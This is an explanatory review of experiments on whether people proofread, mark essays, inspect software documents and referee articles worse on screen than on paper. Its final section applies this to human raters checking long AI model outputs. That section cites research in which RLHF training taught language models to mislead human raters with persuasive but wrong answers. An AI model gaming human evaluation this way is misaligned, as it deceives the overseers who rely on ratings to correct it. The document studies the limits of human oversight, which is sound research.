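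Ziefle (1998) gives another reason to doubt that image quality fully explains the difference between screen and paper. Twenty students read magazine articles in dark letters on light grey, on paper and on a 19-inch CRT at two resolutions. They found 78.1% of the misspellings on paper, 73.2% on the screen at 120 dots per inch and 69.9% at 60. Both screen results were significantly worse than paper, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Students read at 201, 182 and 179 words per minute, respectively. Doubling the resolution therefore added only 3 words per minute, whereas the IBM group had already come close to paper's speed with about 85 dots per inch. Ziefle suggested that an effect of resolution could be hidden by differences in how people proofread, since some read for meaning and others scan for odd-looking words.

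### Why most IBM experiments found no loss in accuracy

Only one of the IBM group's 12 accuracy experiments found a significant advantage for normal print, compared with five of the six from other teams. Vitello finds it unclear why IBM's results were so different, but a likely reason is that IBM's experiments generally collected less data. Multiplying the number of readers by the number of errors each would have met gives a rough count of the chances to find an error. IBM's 11 accuracy experiments from 1987 had between about 80 and 400 chances on each display, and Gujar and colleagues had 200. Creed and colleagues had 540 and 864 in their two experiments, Ziefle about 900, Wright and Lickorish 1,248 in each group, and Wilkinson and Robinshaw nearly 1,900 on the screen.

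The larger experiments generally found a loss and the smaller ones generally didn't, as one would expect if the true loss were modest in all of them. The exception is Gould and Grischkowsky's day-long experiment, which had by far the most data but found no significant difference. But its gap of 3 points was slightly larger than the one Wright and Lickorish found significant, so the typists may have varied more in how much the screen affected them.

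Inexperience with computers could also have caused some of the early losses, and Vitello does not rule this out. *Proofreading on Paper and Screens* (Oliver, 1993) found that inexperienced and experienced users performed differently on a screen but not on paper, which would be hard to explain if the experienced users were simply better proofreaders. Among Seibel's students, however, those with two years of computer experience or less found one more error than the others. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the loss should have faded as computers became common, but in 1998 Ziefle's students still missed 5 to 8 percentage points more errors on screen than on paper, a larger gap than Wright and Lickorish's panel had in 1983.

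## Do proofreaders miss more errors on modern screens?

People seem to miss more errors on modern screens than on paper in some conditions, but the largest set of experiments found no increase in missed errors. None of the experiments since 2000 that Vitello reviewed found that people still proofread significantly more slowly on a screen than on paper.

Vitello searched for every peer-reviewed comparison of proofreading on screen and on paper. The search found 13 articles, and Vitello was able to read 12 of them, which contained 26 experiments. Vitello found no conclusive evidence that people generally proofread worse on screens, especially good modern ones, and concluded that the research does not support using paper by default. Paper is probably still better in some conditions, but Vitello found no theory that could predict which ones.

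Many guides for writers give the opposite advice. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Polishing and Proofreading*, for example, says proofreading "happens best on paper" because writers overlook their own mistakes when they are used to seeing the text on screen. The experiments don't show whether this is true, because the participants proofread other people's writing.

### Three experiments that found a loss

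Only seven of the 26 experiments date from after 2000, and four teams ran them. Three of the teams found that people missed more errors on screen.

Wharton-Michael (2008) had university students, most of them in journalism, correct newspaper articles of about 550 words. Each article contained 17 planted surface errors, such as misspellings, grammatical slips and repeated words, and the students had eight minutes. They corrected an average of 9.77 errors (57%) on paper and 7.78 (46%) on screen. Most of the difference came from an article about smoking, where the average was 10.54 on paper and 7.33 on screen. On an article about the music service Napster, the averages were 9.01 and 8.25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

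Students corrected the paper version by hand and the screen version with Track Changes in Microsoft Word. Vitello suspects that this contributed to the difference. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because students used the same tools for both articles and the loss was four times as large in one of them. Perhaps the errors in the smoking article were more awkward to correct in Word, but nobody has checked.

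Hargis and colleagues (2017) mainly studied how well younger and older adults judge their own proofreading. They added a screen condition in a follow-up experiment and mentioned it only briefly in their discussion. Young adults had three minutes for each of two texts, which averaged 236 words and contained 16 misspellings and grammatical errors. On paper, they found an average of 8.74 errors in one text and 8.97 in the other. They found significantly fewer on screen, but the article doesn't report the screen average or the type of screen, so the size of the difference is unknown. The researchers might not have mentioned this side result if they had found no difference.

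Shibata and colleagues (2015) had 24 people each proofread four one-page newspaper columns in Japanese, two on paper and two on an iPad. Each column contained five planted errors that readers could find only by following the meaning, such as "increased" where the context required "decreased". Readers had four minutes per column and reported errors aloud on both media. They found about 60% of the errors on paper and 50% on the iPad.

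### Five experiments that found none

The other four experiments in Vitello's review came from a single team. Köpper (2015) describes them in detail in *Lesen am Bildschirm*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Düsseldorf. Separate groups of 62 to 79 people, most of them students, proofread short stories on paper or on a screen. The stories had a misspelling or grammatical error about every 29 words, and readers called out each error they found with its line number. Their score was the number of errors found minus the number of false alarms.

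In Köpper's experiments, scores did not differ significantly between paper and screen, and the averages were slightly higher on screen each time. In the first experiment, people read seven stories for three minutes each, either on paper or on a 15-inch MacBook Pro. She then tripled the total reading time to 63 minutes, in case people had been compensating for a more difficult display with effort they could not sustain. In the third experiment she added a group with a dimmer screen, and in the last she replaced the laptop with an iPad lying at the same angle as the paper. People also read significantly faster on the iPad, at about 325 words in two minutes compared with 300 on paper.

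The scores depend on speed as well as accuracy, because a faster reader comes across more errors. The 25 extra words people read on the iPad would contain about one extra error, which is enough to explain the slightly higher score without any gain in accuracy. In the laptop experiments, people read roughly as much on both media, so those scores allow a fairer comparison.

Vitello's review missed at least one experiment. In *The effect of format on performance*, Eden and Eshet-Alkalai (2013) had 93 university students edit 600-word papers in print and digital formats. The students had to find errors and also improve the writing, which is closer to an editor's job than calling out misspellings. Their performance did not differ significantly between formats, either overall or for any category of error, and they finished faster on screen. Vitello's search terms were all based on the word "proofreading",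 which may be why the review missed this article on "editing", and it may have missed others like it.

| Team | People per medium | Planted errors per text | Time per text | Paper | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton-Michael | 42 | 17 surface errors in 550 words | 8 minutes | 57% found | 46% found |
| Hargis and colleagues | 31 | 16 surface errors in 236 words | 3 minutes | 55% and 56% found | Significantly fewer |
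| Shibata and colleagues | 24, each using both | 5 meaning errors on one page | 4 minutes | About 60% found | About 50% found |
| Köpper, four experiments | 62–79 | 20 or 30 surface errors in 540–880 words | 2 or 3 minutes | Net scores of 8 to 12 | Net scores of 8 to 12 |
| Eden and Eshet-Alkalai | 93 in all | Several categories in 600 words | Not stated | No significant difference | No significant difference |

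### Counting experiments or counting teams

Vitello describes the findings on accuracy as mixed, but how mixed they look depends on whether one counts experiments or articles. Three of the seven experiments in the review favour paper, as do three of the four articles. The proportions differ because Köpper's team published four of the experiments in one article. Adding Eden and Eshet-Alkalai makes the figures three of eight experiments and three of five articles.

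Both ways of counting have merit. Köpper's team tested about 600 people, more than three times as many as the other three teams in the review combined, so its results are unlikely to be due to chance. But its four experiments used the same kind of story, the same scoring and the same way of reporting errors. If some feature of that method hides a loss, it would have done so in all four. Counting articles guards against this, but it gives Köpper's 600 readers no more weight than Shibata's 24.

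Chance alone does not explain the lower accuracy on screens well. If the medium made no difference, the probability that at least three of five teams would find a significant advantage for paper would be less than one in a thousand. Selective publication would raise that probability, perhaps by a lot in so small a field. More likely, people proofread somewhat less accurately on screens under certain working conditions that Köpper's experiments did not reproduce.

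### How many readers would an experiment need?

Suppose people really find 75% of errors on paper and 70% on screen. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of times that someone on each medium has to either catch or miss an error is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.70\times0.30)}{(0.75-0.70)^2}\approx1{,}250$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With 20 errors per person, this would take about 62 people on each medium.

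That calculation treats every judgement as independent, but a careful reader catches more of all the errors than a careless one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's results are from error to error. It is 0 if catching one error has no bearing on whether the same person catches the next, and 1 if people catch either everything or nothing. With m errors per person, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 errors and a ρ of 0.1,

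$$\text{readers per medium}=\frac{1{,}250\times(1+19\times0.1)}{20}\approx180$$

A ρ of 0.1 is realistic. In Hargis's first text, people reading on paper found an average of 55% of the 16 errors. If they had all been equally skilled, the variance of their scores would have been about 4.0, but it was 10.0 (a standard deviation of 3.17). Setting 10.0/4.0 equal to 1 + 15ρ gives a ρ of 0.10, and the same calculation for the other text gives 0.05. Even with a ρ of 0.05, the experiment would need about 120 readers per medium.

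Most proofreading experiments had around 20 participants per group. If each participant checks a text containing 20 errors, and the correlation between one reader's detections of different errors (ρ) is 0.1, an experiment with separate screen and paper groups of that size has only about a 15% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point drop in the share of errors caught on screen. The true drop would have to be about 16 points for that chance to reach 80%.

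Even if every proofreader's detection rate were 5 percentage points lower on a screen, about six in seven experiments of the usual size would report no significant difference. This undermines Vitello's argument that if using a screen were the main cause of poor accuracy, most experiments should have found a loss.

At a ρ of 0.1, an experiment would need about 125 readers per medium even if each of them checked an unlimited number of errors, because a small group may happen to include better proofreaders. Having everyone read on both media largely solves this problem. If differences in skill cancelled out completely, just under 60 people with 20 errors on each medium would be enough. Köpper avoided this design because people who have tried both media can put more effort into the one that seems harder, which would hide a real difference.

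Her own experiments come closest to the necessary size. Each reader encountered about 120 to 380 errors, so at a ρ of 0.1 the margin of error on the detection rate would be about 5 percentage points for each experiment and 2.5 for all four combined. The true margins were wider because the scores also varied with reading speed. An average loss of 5 points would probably still have shown up in at least one experiment, but a loss of 1 or 2 points could easily have gone undetected. Many of the losses on early screens were larger than that.

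### Time limits and surface errors

The modern experiments give little support to the idea that time pressure makes people miss more surface errors on screen, though it does appear to widen the comprehension gap. Köpper's readers had a time limit and instructions to work as quickly and accurately as possible, and they did no worse on screen. They read about 170 words per minute. Wharton-Michael's and Hargis's students missed more errors on screen, even though they had enough time to go through their texts at least twice at that speed.

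Köpper's readers didn't have to finish each story within the three-minute limit, though. When time ran out, they reported how far they had got and went on to the next one. As in most of the early experiments, they could stay accurate by slowing down, unlike an editor who has to finish a report by a deadline. Her results therefore count against applying the time-pressure account to surface errors, but they don't rule out that proofreaders miss more errors on screen when they have to finish the text.

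Shibata's readers may have felt more time pressure. A trial ended early only if they reported all five errors, and on average they used 219 of the 240 seconds on paper and 225 on the iPad. The experiment had no group with unlimited time, so it can't show whether the limit contributed to the loss.

### Touching and marking the text

Shibata and colleagues think people found fewer errors on the iPad because they touched the text less. On paper, readers more often pointed at words or slid a finger or pen along the lines, which may help them keep their place, slow down, or compare two distant phrases. One participant touched the iPad cautiously after it unexpectedly enlarged a page, and another hesitated to touch it because the panel was so smooth and glassy. People who touched the text more also found more errors (r = 0.45). But with only 24 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from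 0.06 to 0.72, and careful readers may both touch the text more and find more errors.

Vitello's objection that the experimenters did not manipulate touching holds for the comparison with the iPad, but not for another experiment, which used only paper. The same 24 people proofread under three rules: no touching, touching without writing, or touching and writing. They found significantly fewer errors when they could not touch the page, and being allowed to write made no further difference.

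This is good evidence that touching the text helps on paper, or at least that forbidding it does harm. Two participants said afterwards that they usually touched text without being aware of it, and the effort of keeping their hands away may have distracted people with this habit. The experiment does not show that less touching caused the loss on the iPad. Showing that would require a comparison in which people also touched the iPad freely, with its page-moving gestures switched off.

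Vitello also counts Köpper's iPad experiment against the explanation, because touching was restricted on both media and the iPad readers did no worse. But if paper's advantage comes from being easy to touch, restricting touch on both media should remove it. Vitello's better objection is that, across all the experiments reviewed, there is no obvious link between how freely people could handle the text and whether they did worse on screen.

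Clumsy marking tools could also make people leave doubtful cases unmarked on a screen. Wharton-Michael counted only errors found, so reluctance to make changes may explain some of the loss in that experiment. Readers in Köpper's and Shibata's experiments called out errors on both media, so marking tools gave them no reason to hold back on screen and can't explain the loss that Shibata found.

### Screen angle and display

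In her laptop experiments, Köpper kept the usual difference in angle, with the screen at 75° to the horizontal and the paper at 15°. The angle did not appear to affect accuracy, as scores were about the same on both media whether the screen was upright or flat.

Angle may still affect visual attention. In *Paper vs. screen*, Nibaudeau and Poirel (2026) separated the effect of angle from that of the medium by testing four groups, 68 students in all, on flat paper, tilted paper, a flat laptop screen or a tilted one. The students saw large letters made up of small ones and had to name either the large or the small letters. They were equally fast on paper and on screen. On a tilted surface, the large letters interfered with naming the small ones more than the small letters interfered with naming the large ones. On a flat surface, the interference was about equal in both directions. These differences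 between flat and tilted surfaces were only just significant, and Nibaudeau and Poirel urge caution.

Naming letters in a grid is very different from proofreading, but a tilted display could plausibly make proofreading harder too, because finding a misspelling requires noticing a small detail inside a familiar larger shape. An experiment that compares an upright monitor with a flat printout can't separate any effect of tilt from an effect of the screen itself.

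Another possible cause is polarity, or whether letters are darker or lighter than their background. Piepenbrock and colleagues (2013), among others cited by Köpper, found that people read dark letters on a light background more easily than the reverse. Polarity may therefore have hurt proofreaders on the early green-on-black monitors. It can't explain why Shibata found a loss and Köpper didn't, because both used black letters on white for screen and paper. The effect could return for people who use dark mode, which the modern proofreading experiments have not compared with paper.

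Sharper screens probably won't help much either. In two further experiments, Köpper compared tablets with 132 and 264 pixels per inch. At an ordinary reading distance, the eye can barely distinguish individual pixels at the higher density. She found no difference in proofreading speed or accuracy, although people using the lower-resolution display reported more headaches and muscle discomfort.

### Eyestrain and the preference for paper

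About 80% of the people in Köpper's first experiment preferred reading on paper and 7% preferred the screen, even though they proofread equally well on both. One reason may be discomfort, since people in all three laptop experiments reported more eyestrain after reading on the screen.

Many participants blamed the screen's brightness for their eyestrain. But when Köpper dimmed the screen to slightly below the brightness of the paper, people reading on it still reported more eyestrain than people reading on paper. She thinks the screen's angle is a more likely cause. People look almost straight ahead at an upright screen, which exposes more of the eye to the air and dries it faster than looking down at a desk. People also tend to blink less at a computer.

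When the iPad was at the same 15° angle as the paper, the difference in eyestrain disappeared. This fits Vitello's explanation, but the iPad also differed from the laptop in other ways and the texts were shorter, so she considers the conclusion tenuous without a direct comparison of the same screen at different angles.

Sore eyes did not make people less accurate, but they may have tried harder to compensate. If so, they kept up the extra effort for 63 minutes, although changing stories every three minutes may have helped them stay alert. Köpper points out that office workers may spend eight or nine hours a day at a screen, and nobody has tested modern screens for that long.

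Vitello suggests that discomfort may explain why many proofreaders believe they do worse on screen. They may mistake discomfort for poor performance. Proofreaders can also do worse on screen without realizing it. Hargis's participants predicted similar accuracy on both media but missed more errors on screen. Shibata's participants felt more tired and less able to concentrate on the iPad and found fewer errors, yet they did not rate their ability to find errors any lower. Proofreaders' own impressions are therefore weak evidence for or against printing a document.

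### The shortage of tests with meaning errors

Of the seven modern experiments in Vitello's review, only Shibata's used meaning errors, so the other six can't show whether people miss more of these on a screen. The 10-point loss in Shibata's experiment has a margin of error of about 8 points, judging by the reported test statistic. The texts fitted on one page, and the contradictory statements were never far apart. Shibata and Omura's earlier experiment, in which people proofread while consulting other documents, also favoured paper, but it comes from the same line of research. No independent team has repeated either result with meaning errors in a long document.

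Research on critical reading offers little help here. *Print or digital?* (2007), a conference paper on how people evaluate news stories, reports that high-school students did better with digital news and college students did better with print. Evaluating a news story is more like checking it for errors of meaning than hunting for misspellings is, but it is not proofreading, and a reader may evaluate a story well and still miss a wrong number in it.

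The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. Each person could check long reports on screen and on paper, with figures that don't add up, claims that contradict earlier pages and an equal number of misspellings. If the screen mainly affects how well people follow the meaning, switching from paper to screen should increase missed meaning errors more than missed misspellings. If clumsy marking tools are to blame, both should increase about equally, provided the corrections take the same effort.

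## Do examiners, software inspectors and revisers judge long documents worse on screen?

Examiners give essays much the same marks on screen as on paper, and software inspectors find about as many defects with an on-screen tool as with a printout. The marking studies compared only marks, so examiners may still overlook more individual mistakes on screen. Both jobs resemble judging a long AI-written text more than checking spelling does, because the reader has to assess the content and reach a verdict.

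### Marking essays on screen

When UK exam boards began sending scanned scripts to examiners' computers, researchers at Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, tested whether the marks would change. Johnson and Nádas (2009), in *An investigation into marker reliability and some qualitative aspects of on-screen essay marking*, studied 12 examiners of GCSE English Literature, which pupils in England take at about 16. Shiell, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Extended essay marking on screen*, repeated the study with 12 examiners of A-level History, which pupils take at about 18. The English essays averaged 573 words and the History essays about 900.

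Each study used 180 essays, and each examiner marked half on paper and half on screen. Some examiners began with paper and others with the screen. Senior examiners also marked every essay on paper, and their marks served as the reference.

The History examiners' marks, out of a maximum of 60, differed from the reference marks by an average of 5.82 on paper and 5.74 on screen. If every mark is independent, the margin of error on the difference between those averages is about 0.4, so marking on screen is unlikely to have moved examiners more than about 0.3 marks further from the reference. The true margin is somewhat wider because only 12 people gave the marks. Even so, this null result is much more informative than one from a proofreading experiment with 20 readers per group. The reference marks were also given on paper, which should have favoured paper if the medium affected marking.

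The English examiners gave an average of 21.62 marks out of 30 on paper and 21.73 on screen. The distance from the reference marks did not differ significantly between paper and screen for 11 of the 12 examiners. The other examiner's marks were closer to the reference on screen.

The only significant difference was that the History examiners marked more leniently on screen, giving 0.44 marks more, and this only just reached significance. In the same analysis, differences between examiners explained about 100 times as much of the variation as the medium did. The English results add little support for greater leniency on screen, since seven examiners gave higher average marks on screen and five on paper.

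Shiell and colleagues list four earlier studies, including the English one, in which the medium had a negligible effect on marking accuracy. The essays ranged from 150 to 600 words. However, Johnson and Nádas cite one of the four, Fowles (2008), as finding significantly lower correlations between the marks when examiners re-marked essays on screen than when they re-marked them on paper. Both descriptions could be right, because a small drop in correlation can be statistically significant if there are enough scripts. Even so, the drop suggests that examiners may mark a little less consistently on screen.

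### Similar marks from different ways of reading

Marking on screen changed how examiners worked more than it changed their marks. The researchers watched six English examiners and four History examiners. They tended to read straight through an essay on screen, and went back to earlier passages more often on paper. In interviews, half of the History examiners said they were less likely to return to essays they had already marked on screen. One recalled thinking, "can I be bothered with all this clicking and faffing". But the four History examiners the researchers watched rarely looked at other essays in either medium.

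Examiners also seemed to remember less about where things were when they read on screen. Johnson and Nádas asked five of them to recall where they had made their first two annotations in an essay. All five remembered the right page for at least one annotation on paper, but only two did on screen. This fits the idea that scrolling weakens a reader's mental map of a text, but five people and a couple of annotations each are very little evidence.

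The History examiners made an average of 35 annotations per essay on paper and only 6 on screen. Slightly more than half of the difference came from types of annotation that the software did not offer. Most of the rest came from underlining, lines in the margin and ticks. Without all of these, examiners made about 4.4 annotations per essay both on paper and on screen. The English examiners used the software's ten types of annotation about as often on screen as on paper, so examiners don't always annotate less on screen.

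The English examiners did lose the freedom to write margin comments in their own words, which may matter more to a person checking for errors. On paper they wrote nearly four such comments per essay, some of them tentative, such as "possibly" or "could be clearer". The software offered only fixed labels in the margin, and one examiner described saving the remarks that wouldn't fit for the final comment. A reader with a half-formed doubt about a claim needs a way to record it, and the labels allowed only definite judgements.

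Both groups rated screen marking as more demanding. For the English examiners, the main reason was frustration, which eased as they got used to the software. The History examiners mostly blamed physical demands and tiredness, especially from looking at the screen. Johnson and Nádas suggested that examiners had enough spare mental capacity to absorb the extra work without losing accuracy, and recommended a test with longer essays. The History essays were more than 50% longer than the English ones, and accuracy still did not fall.

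That is only a modest test of the explanation, because a 900-word essay takes less than five minutes to read, and the researchers gave examiners plenty of time and relatively few essays. The marks also had no consequences for any pupil. If spare capacity protects accuracy, examiners who mark hundreds of scripts to a deadline may have less protection.

### Why a missed error may not change the mark

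A mark combines many impressions, so overlooking one mistake changes it only slightly. Suppose a History essay contains ten factual errors, and every error an examiner notices costs half a mark. An examiner who notices six on paper and five on screen has a detection rate of 60% on paper and 50% on screen. The expected change in the mark is

$$10\times0.5\times(0.60-0.50)=0.5$$

or half a mark out of 60. In the History study, the marks scattered around the reference with a standard deviation of more than 7. If that scatter follows a normal curve centred on the reference, a shift of half a mark would increase the average distance from the reference by only about 0.01 marks. A substantial loss in error detection could therefore leave the usual measure of marking accuracy almost unchanged.

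If examiners missed more errors on screen, the main sign would be slightly more generous marking. The half mark in the example is close to the 0.44 that Shiell and colleagues found, but the match results from the numbers chosen for the example and doesn't show that their examiners missed more errors. Examiners who read less thoroughly may also miss good points, which would lower the marks. The two kinds of oversight could cancel out, leaving the average mark unchanged although the examiner noticed fewer errors and fewer good points.

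Johnson and Nádas checked whether examiners based their marks on the same qualities in both media. Senior examiners compared essays and named 21 qualities that set them apart, such as insight into characters' motives and precise development of points. The medium did not significantly affect which of these qualities influenced the marks. Shiell and colleagues likewise found that examiners recognised essay quality equally well in both media. This is good evidence that examiners form similar overall judgements on screen and on paper. However, marks may not show whether examiners notice errors, since a well-argued essay with two wrong dates may score about the same either way. To measure error detection, experimenters would have to plant such mistakes and ask examiners to report them.

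### Counting defects in software documents

Software inspectors report individual defects. Each inspector reads a program or its specification alone, then the group usually meets to agree on a list. Researchers can measure error detection directly by planting defects beforehand.

*A Comparison of Tool-Based and Paper-Based Software Inspection* (Macdonald and Miller, 1998) reports an experiment in which 43 students inspected two C++ programs of about 150 lines each, using paper and an on-screen tool called ASSIST. The students found about as many defects and raised about as many false alarms with either medium. The numbers of defects gained and lost in their meetings were also similar for the two media. If each student used both media, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations of the students' difference scores, so it could easily have missed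 a small disadvantage for the screen. The programs would also fit on a few sheets of paper, so students were unlikely to have much trouble moving between distant passages.

Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl (2003), working in Austria, used a much longer document in *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*. It was a requirements specification, which sets out what a program must do, with 47 pages, about 13,000 words and 16 diagrams. It contained 97 planted defects, or one in about 134 words, although a table in the same article gives 93. Every defect was detectable from the specification alone. Looking for faults in a program's requirements is closer to looking for errors of meaning than to checking spelling.

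Students inspected specifications about as effectively with an on-screen tool as on paper, and with significantly less effort, according to *An Experiment Family to Investigate the Defect Detection Effect of Tool-Support* (2003). The three experiments used nearly identical specifications. In the first two, between 1999 and 2001, students worked on paper, and 133 of them used a checklist. In 2002, another 37 used the same kind of checklist with a tool called GRIP. Proofreaders on early screens, by contrast, were slower and in some experiments also missed more errors.

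The result is encouraging for long documents, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the paper and tool groups came from different years. The 2002 students may have been better inspectors or better trained, which could hide worse performance on screen. GRIP also guides inspectors through the process and collects their reports, which may save enough clerical work to make up for a disadvantage of the screen itself.

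*A family of experiments to investigate the effects of groupware* (2006) reports comparable effectiveness for individual inspectors and for teams, but significantly less overlap between the defects that teammates found. Less overlap should raise a team's total if individuals find as many defects as before, so an unchanged total would mean that individuals found somewhat fewer. The comparable results could therefore include a small gain for teams or a small loss for individuals.

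The team meetings are a separate source of error. In the first paper experiment, meetings discarded an average of 32.2% of the true defects that individuals had found, but also found new ones, which reduced the net loss to 8.9%. Meetings with the tool discarded only 2.7%, but Grünbacher and colleagues had also changed the goal. Paper teams were supposed to look for new defects too, while teams with the tool only had to separate true defects from false alarms, so the contrast can't show that the screen made the meetings better.

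False alarms were harder to remove. Meetings with the tool removed an average of 15.5% of them (4% to 30% across teams), so most stayed on the final list. Grünbacher and colleagues had no detailed figures on false alarms for the paper meetings. They suspect that the lack of a clear definition of a defect was part of the problem, since inspectors found it harder to tell true defects from false alarms in the introductory chapter than in the diagrams. People who check ordinary prose for faulty claims may have the same difficulty, whether they work on screen or on paper.

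### Refereeing and revising

Academic referees also give both a verdict and specific criticisms. In *Investigating Referees' Requirements in an Electronic Medium* (Visible Language, 1984), Wright and Lickorish asked eight senior researchers to referee two articles of about 2,800 words. Each researcher read one as a printout and the other on a 12-inch monitor with white letters on black. The page layouts were identical.

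Refereeing took an average of 35.6 minutes on screen and 29.5 on paper, but the difference was not significant. Most of the extra time went on the first reading. Referees rated the articles slightly more favourably on screen, the same direction as the History marks, but that difference was not significant either. Wright and Lickorish thought the referees might have been making allowances for their irritation with the screen.

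The eight referees disagreed far too much for such a small group to reveal a modest effect of reading on screen. Their recommendations on one article ranged from publishing it unchanged to rejecting it. The number of comments in their reports also depended much more on the referee than on the medium. Four referees averaged 20.8 comments on screen and 21.5 on paper, while the other four averaged 12.6 and 12.1. Nobody had planted errors in the articles, so similar numbers of comments do not show that referees caught similar shares of the mistakes on screen and on paper.

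Unlike the examiners, the referees turned back to an earlier page more often on screen (5.3 times) than on paper (3.3), though the difference was not reliable. The referees could turn a page with a single key, so clumsy marking software may partly explain why the examiners read more linearly on screen. Seven of the eight referees still found it harder to move between sections on screen, and several felt less sure afterwards where they had read something.

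Wright and Lickorish were particularly interested in how people combine reading with writing. On screen, the referees could put only three symbols in the margin (a question mark, an exclamation mark and an S). Half of them did not annotate the text and made notes on a paper pad instead. All of the referees wrote their final reports by hand, and none complained about that part of the task. Wright and Lickorish predicted that writing the report on the same screen would cause new problems, because a referee would want to see the article, private notes and draft report together. Their experiment did not test this prediction, but it is plausible and relevant to any rating interface that puts the text and the response on one display.

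The results for examiners and inspectors may not apply to translation revisers, who have the added demand of comparing two texts and looking for errors of meaning as well as language. Shibata and Omura's proofreaders, who also had to consult other documents as they worked, were faster and more accurate on paper.

### Trained judges and students

The three kinds of work differ in both the people who did it and the outcome that researchers measured.

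| Work | Judges | Document | What the researchers measured | Paper and screen compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marking (Johnson and Nádas; Shiell and colleagues) | 12 examiners in each study | Essays averaging 573 and 900 words | Distance from reference marks | About equal |
| Inspecting code (Macdonald and Miller) | 43 students | Two programs of about 150 lines | Defects found and false alarms | About equal |
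| Inspecting specifications (Grünbacher and colleagues) | 133 students on paper, 37 with the tool | 13,000 words and 16 diagrams | Defects found and effort | Similar detection, less effort with the tool |
| Refereeing (Wright and Lickorish) | 8 senior academics | Two articles of about 2,800 words | Verdicts, comments and time | No significant differences |

These experiments provide no evidence that training reduces the gap between screen and paper. The History examiners, who had an average of 16.8 years' experience, were no less accurate on screen, but the student inspectors also did about as well with a tool as on paper. The experiments could not easily have detected an effect of training, because the trained judges gave verdicts while the students looked for defects, and a few missed errors affect a verdict much less than a count of defects.

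Grünbacher and colleagues defend their use of students by citing Höst and colleagues, who found no significant differences between students and professionals on small judgement tasks. Inspecting a 47-page specification is a larger task, and professionals who do it regularly may have better ways of keeping track of a long document. To find out whether that helps them on screen, researchers would have to give professionals and students the same document with the same planted errors, and randomly assign each person to paper or screen.

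## Do on-screen rating interfaces cause errors in long model outputs to be missed?

No published experiment seems to have compared how well people check the same model outputs on paper and on screen, so the claim that a rating interface makes people miss errors is inferred from experiments on other texts. People do miss many errors when they check long model outputs on screen, but the best-documented reasons, such as difficult content and convincing writing, would apply to a printout too.

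### What raters see and do

Researchers often do not describe the rating interface in their papers. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom et al., 2023) surveyed 162 papers on systems that summarise long documents. In 44 of them, people evaluated long summaries, but only nine papers described the raters' instructions or interface. In 37, raters judged the whole summary at once, by scoring it or choosing between two summaries.

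In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge either programs or answers to questions about a long passage. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had crowd workers look up whether single sentences from a chatbot's responses were accurate. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had specialists check deep research reports, which AI systems write after searching the web.

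| Study | What raters judged | Time | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Clauses from summaries of about 200 words, against sources of 3,100 or 5,200 words | Typically 41 seconds per clause in one test | Supported by the source or not |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | An answer and the argument for it, against a passage of about 5,000 tokens | 3-minute limit | Confidence that the answer is right, in five steps |
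| Wen and colleagues, code | A program, which raters could run on their own test cases | 10-minute limit | The same |
| Jain and colleagues | One sentence at a time, with web searches | About 2.4 minutes per sentence | A verdict on its accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | 40 claims from each report, against the research literature | Up to hours for a hard claim | Verdict, short justification and type of error |

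In all of these tasks except the programming one, raters compare the output with something else, so they have to move between texts as well as read. Their software helps with this. Krishna and colleagues questioned five raters, of whom four searched the source by keyword throughout and the fifth did so for biomedical articles. Huang and colleagues' interface showed the report on the left and the verdict form on the right, and let experts jump from a claim to its place in the report.

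Interfaces also differ in how raters record errors. In *FaithBench* (2024), annotators selected every suspect passage in a summary, labelled it and added a note. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), they gave a single verdict on whether a statement was consistent with a source, rated their confidence and wrote a short explanation. A rater who has found one error can give a yes-or-no verdict without looking for another, so researchers can't use such verdicts to measure what share of errors people find.

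### How many errors do raters miss?

Huang and colleagues provide the most relevant figures for long reports. They had PhD students check claims in reports on fields in which the students had published. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which were errors the researchers had planted. The students judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, although they knew that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

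This figure measures accuracy rather than the detection rate, but it sets limits on the detection rate. It corresponds to 87 correct judgements. Assuming that the scoring only distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones, the experts caught 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%) if they judged all 23 true claims correctly, and 87 (73%) if they judged all the true claims incorrectly. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 84%.

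Raters in an experiment by Krishna and colleagues did much better. They judged 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses from summaries of stories, and were right 93% of the time. Even if every mistake was a missed error, they caught 86% of the altered clauses. Both groups worked on screen, so the screen can't explain the difference between them. The tasks were very different. A rater could check a clause against a single document, while an expert checking a scientific claim had to find and weigh several papers. The errors Krishna and colleagues planted were also simpler, such as a wrong name or an added "not".

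People also miss errors when they are building reference datasets. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled factually consistent, this time reviewing possible errors suggested by a language model. They found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries (26%). *STORYSUMM* (2024) compared three ways of checking summaries, and each found errors that the other two missed. Two unfaithful summaries were caught only by ordinary annotators, four only by experts, and six only by people working with model suggestions. The errors that were easy to find tended to concern central events in the story, while the hard ones were often small details, such as a wrong pronoun.

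None of this is evidence of a screen effect. Many errors are left to find, so a better medium could in principle help, but a second reader or a different method of checking also finds errors that the first reader missed, with no need to print the text.

### Separating the medium from other causes

Wen and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of how persuasively an output is written. They trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce outputs that a simulated human rater would score highly. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which, using the same interface and time limits. The comparison used only problems that both versions of a model had got wrong.

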